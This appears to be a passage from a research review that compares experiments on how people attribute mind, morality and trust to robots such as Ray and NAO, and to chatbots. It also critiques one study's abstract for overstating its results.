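The abstract's more specific claims do not match the results. One is that perceived task interactions fostered functional trust. Trust was higher among students who were assigned the task, not among those who perceived their interaction as one, and this difference was on a question about trust in general. Capacity trustworthiness, the study's measure of functional trust, did not differ significantly in either analysis.

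Another claim in the abstract is that perceived play fostered moral trust. Students who perceived a game did rate Ray as more morally trustworthy than those who perceived a task, but the abstract omits that students who perceived a conversation gave the highest ratings. The article's conclusion fits the data better, linking functional trust to the task itself and moral trust to interactions that students saw as social or playful.

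According to the abstract, perceived play also led to an "attitude shift over time". The researchers didn't measure this shift, because students judged Ray only once, after the activity. The claim is based on how often the students mentioned time.

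## How the findings compare with other experiments

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2021 experiment, so the best comparisons are with studies that varied something related, such as a robot's purpose or behavior. Researchers have changed how much mind people see in a robot, mostly by changing what people read or watched about it, but these effects tend to shrink or disappear when people meet the robot in person.

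### Reading about a robot's purpose

In *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, Wang and Krumhuber (2018) asked 151 people in London libraries and cafés to read short profiles of four robots. The profiles described the same basic abilities, such as learning movements from a demonstrator. One group also read that the robots could do economic jobs, such as selling goods in a store, and another that they could do social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company. A control group read nothing about jobs.

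On average, people rated the social robots' capacity for emotion at 25.9 out of 100, compared with 13.5 for the economic robots and 11.6 for robots with no stated job. Ratings of cognition, meaning self-control and rational thought, hardly differed (68.3, 68.5 and 64.6). In a later online experiment, 172 people saw pictures of robots. Describing a robot as having high social value raised its emotion rating to 36.9, from 24.7 without a description. Describing it as having low economic value lowered its cognition rating from 60.1 to 51.3.

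These results resemble the prediction by Banks and colleagues that social interaction would make Ray seem more capable of feeling. But readers can also infer something about a robot's design from its written purpose, and these readers had very little other information. A companion for lonely people probably has some way to respond to emotion, whereas a chat about triangles reveals no more about Ray's design than a game would.

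### Meeting the robot in person

In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) tried to influence how much mind people attributed to NAO, a small humanoid robot, both online and face to face. In one online experiment, 77 people saw a picture of NAO with one of two texts, which gave the same facts but suggested that it had either a lot of mind or little. In another, 62 people watched videos of NAO doing a puzzle. It either behaved socially, for example by waving, looking at its partner and saying "we", or left out most of these behaviours.

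Both manipulations worked. On a five-point scale, ratings averaged 2.79 after the high-mind text and 2.14 after the low-mind text, a difference of 0.76 standard deviations. They averaged 2.39 for the social robot and 1.79 for the less social one, or 0.82 standard deviations apart.

The researchers then had 99 students in Sweden read one of the texts and play the puzzle with NAO itself, which behaved in one of the two ways. Neither the text (p = .534) nor the behavior (p = .344) had a significant effect when they tested mind perception, moral concern and general impressions of the robot together. The averages for mind perception were still in the expected direction, at 2.50 for both the high-mind text and the social behavior, and 2.31 for both the low-mind text and the less social behavior.

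Each of these differences is about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.64. The live experiment therefore makes effects as large as the online estimates unlikely, but it is compatible with modest ones. It also does not establish that meeting a robot weakens the effects. Wallkötter and colleagues compared the live and online results directly and found no significant difference for either the text (p = .069) or the behavior (p = .107). They suggested that a proper test would need more than 200 people.

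They tentatively suggest that a live encounter gives people many sources of information, so each one counts for less. This could also apply to the 2021 experiment. Students may have been influenced more by Ray's face, voice and stock of general replies, which were the same in every activity, than by whether they were talking or playing.

Another possible explanation is that the online participants were paid crowd workers and the live ones were students. Wallkötter and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because age, gender and technical background did not correlate with mind perception in the live experiment. That is weak evidence, since crowd workers and students could respond differently to the same description for other reasons. The video sample was also highly selected, because 170 of the 232 people who completed the survey failed an attention check. Finally, the live session took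 about 25 minutes rather than five, so participants had more time to forget the text.

*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021) found that framing had little effect on moral judgments, both among 410 people who watched a robot named Ray on video and among 76 students who sat in a room with it. Ray stated one of five guiding rules: it did whatever helped itself, helped others, was logical, was good or was normal. It then described how it had acted in seven situations, most of them morally ambiguous. In one, it cheated at trivia because its opponent was cheating.

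The rule had no significant overall effect on how good people thought Ray's actions were or how responsible they held Ray for those actions. The rule did not significantly affect trust either. A few differences appeared in individual situations, but none remained when the researchers compared the rules with each other.

Here the robot talked about cheating and betrayal, and the frame still made little difference, so it is less likely that the neutral triangles were the only reason moral judgments did not differ in the 2021 experiment. But a sentence or two from a robot is a weak intervention, and many people did not take it in as intended. Asked immediately after the video, 66% identified the rule Ray had given, compared with 51% in person, where the question came at the end of the session, and 20% expected from guessing. COVID-19 restrictions also ended the live study early, and students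 in the same session all heard the same rule, which can make a small sample even less informative.

Among students who met Ray in person, those who named a different rule from the one it had stated wanted to stay physically farther away from it. They averaged 2.51, compared with 1.79 for those who named the right one. (Higher scores mean more distance, the reverse of the scoring in the experiment with triangles.) Banks and Koban suggest that people who are uneasy about technology resist what a robot tells them about itself. In the video study, people who named a different rule were somewhat more afraid of technology, though they did not want significantly more distance. As with perceived activity, unease about Ray may have led to these interpretations rather than resulted from them.

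Ray followed the same script on video and in person, so the framing study also allows a rough check on whether presence alone changes how much mind people see in a robot. It seems to have made little difference. According to figures from Koban and Banks, the average rating of Ray's capacity to feel was 3.50 out of 7 on video and 3.36 in person, and 56% of the video viewers and 55% of the students who met Ray said it had a mind. However, the video viewers averaged 46 years old and the students 21, so an effect of age could be hiding an effect of presence.

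Meeting a robot might instead change how strongly people's judgments of it are correlated. In 2024, Banks reported experiments in which people rated whether Ray, a robot, had a mind, was capable of morality, could feel pain and was trustworthy. Online, about half of 400 people saw a human instead of Ray, and the four answers about Ray were consistent enough to combine into one score (reliability .80). When 42 students met either Ray or a human in person, the reliability for Ray was only .56, and no two of the four answers were significantly correlated. Ray's average score was about 3 out of 7, almost the same as online.

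If the judgments really are less closely related in person than online, an activity could affect trust without affecting mind perception, as the 2021 results tentatively suggest. But the live evidence is weak. With about 21 people judging the robot, a correlation has to reach roughly .43 to be significant, and some of the online correlations were only about .24. Correlations that small would probably have been non-significant in the live sample even if the judgments were just as closely related in person. In addition, two thirds of the live participants were information science majors, and many people who met Ray found its hissing air-powered muscles or its stare unsettling.

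### What the robot says and does

Koban and Banks pooled six data sets, which include three groups of students who met Ray in person for different reasons. These groups' ratings differed more than those of the three activity groups in the 2021 experiment.

| What students did with Ray | Number | Capacity to feel (1–7) | Social-moral capacity (1–7) | Said Ray had a mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in or watched tests of how people reason about another's mental states | 74 | 3.73 | 4.07 | 53% |
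| Heard Ray describe ambiguous actions | 76 | 3.36 | 4.49 | 55% |
| Talked, worked or played with triangles | 106 | 2.55 | 3.73 | 47% |

Students rated Ray's social and moral understanding highest after hearing it discuss moral choices and lowest after an activity about triangles. This suggests that the content of an encounter matters more than whether it is a conversation, a task or a game. The comparison is only suggestive, because students were not randomly assigned to the separate studies, and some of those in the mental-state tests saw Ray with a more machinelike face.

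The table also shows that experiments could reach different conclusions about the same encounter if one used only the ratings and another used only the yes-or-no question about whether the robot had a mind. The groups differed by more than a point in how much feeling they saw in Ray, but the shares who said it had a mind were fairly close. Within the pooled studies, each additional point of perceived feeling still multiplied the odds of saying that Ray had a mind by 1.76, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Each additional point of perceived capacity to deal with the world multiplied the odds by 1.40.

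Other experiments also suggest that a robot's conduct and character matter. *Good Robots, Bad Robots* (Banks, 2021) varied whether a robot or a human acted morally, in an online survey and a smaller laboratory study. People generally took bad behavior as a sign of a bad actor, whether human or machine. *Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab Binney, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) kept the activity the same and varied the partner. While in a brain scanner, 42 people played rock-paper-scissors against a human, two different robots and a computer program. They attributed more mind to more humanlike partners, but exploratory analyses suggested that how sociable a partner seemed might matter at least as much.

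### Whether people want to protect a robot

Wang and Krumhuber tested whether a robot's purpose affects people's moral concern for it, which "Forms and Frames" did not measure. They had 110 people imagine that an electromagnetic shock would hit one of four robots, and asked them how willing they would be to sacrifice each robot to spare the others.

| Description of the robot | Perceived capacity to suffer | Willingness to sacrifice it |
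|---|---|---|
| High social value | 3.62 | 2.95 |
| High economic value | 2.29 | 3.60 |
| Low social value | 2.43 | 5.56 |
| Low economic value | 2.35 | 5.45 |

People were least willing to sacrifice the robot with high social value, and Wang and Krumhuber link this to people's belief that it could feel more than the others. That can explain only part of the pattern, because people were also far more willing to protect the robot with high economic value than the two low-value robots, even though they thought it no more able to suffer. People probably protected the robots in large part because they didn't want to lose something useful, as someone might rescue an expensive machine from a fire.

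The live experiment with NAO found no evidence that moral concern is easy to change in person. Moral concern averaged 5.13 after the high-mind text and 5.12 after the low-mind one, and social behavior did not increase it. A robot's shape may not matter much either. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (Banks, 2025) analyzed 1,395 stories in which 465 people imagined humans treating robots well or badly. The stories showed largely the same signs that people saw robots as worthy of moral consideration, whether the robots were humanlike, animal-like or machinelike. None of these studies compared different activities with the same robot, so the effect of talking, working or playing on moral concern remains untested.

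### Conversational AI

A chatbot based on a large language model can respond to what a person says, so it would provide a much better example of social interaction than Ray's stock replies. No one appears to have used such a system to repeat the comparison of conversation, task and play while measuring judgments of mind, morality and trust. Koban and Banks warn against assuming that findings about Ray apply to chatbots, which have no body.

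The closest large experiment varied the topic of conversation, which Banks and colleagues deliberately kept the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British policy debates.

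Over the month, people who had emotional conversations scored 8.6 percentage points higher on reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. They also felt more understood, but found the AI 4.3 points less helpful. Reliance is close to trust but not the same, and someone who debates policy has less reason to bring the AI a personal problem. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, while emotional conversations made the AI more likeable only at first. A single five-minute meeting like the one with Ray might not reveal such changes.

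Kirk and colleagues separately varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking and claiming to have feelings. After four weeks, this had changed people's beliefs about whether AI in general is conscious. Like the studies of Ray's moral behavior, this result shows an effect of how the machine behaves, rather than of the kind of activity people share with it.

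A change of context does not always have an effect. *Watching AI Think* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that display their reasoning, compared two conversational contexts and found no significant difference in how competent the chatbot seemed (p = .874).

Descriptions may still influence people who then use a real chatbot. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited passers-by at places such as fairs and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with a companion made with the app Replika. Beforehand, participants read that it had either a deep mind and emotions or no mind at all. Those who read that it had a mind were somewhat more open to the idea of feeling in tune with it, but no more likely to think that it could enrich their lives. Both groups generally stayed skeptical. The experiment varied what people believed about the chatbot and left the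 activity open, so it is closer to the studies of written descriptions than to the one with triangles.

Language models also let robots mix kinds of interaction more naturally. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a robot run by a language model made small talk with people while they worked on a task together. One participant praised the robot's empathy about their misplaced vacation photos. Another kept talking for ten turns and felt bad about stopping, even though the task was done. These are individual reactions, but the task was the sociable kind that Banks and colleagues thought might build trust.
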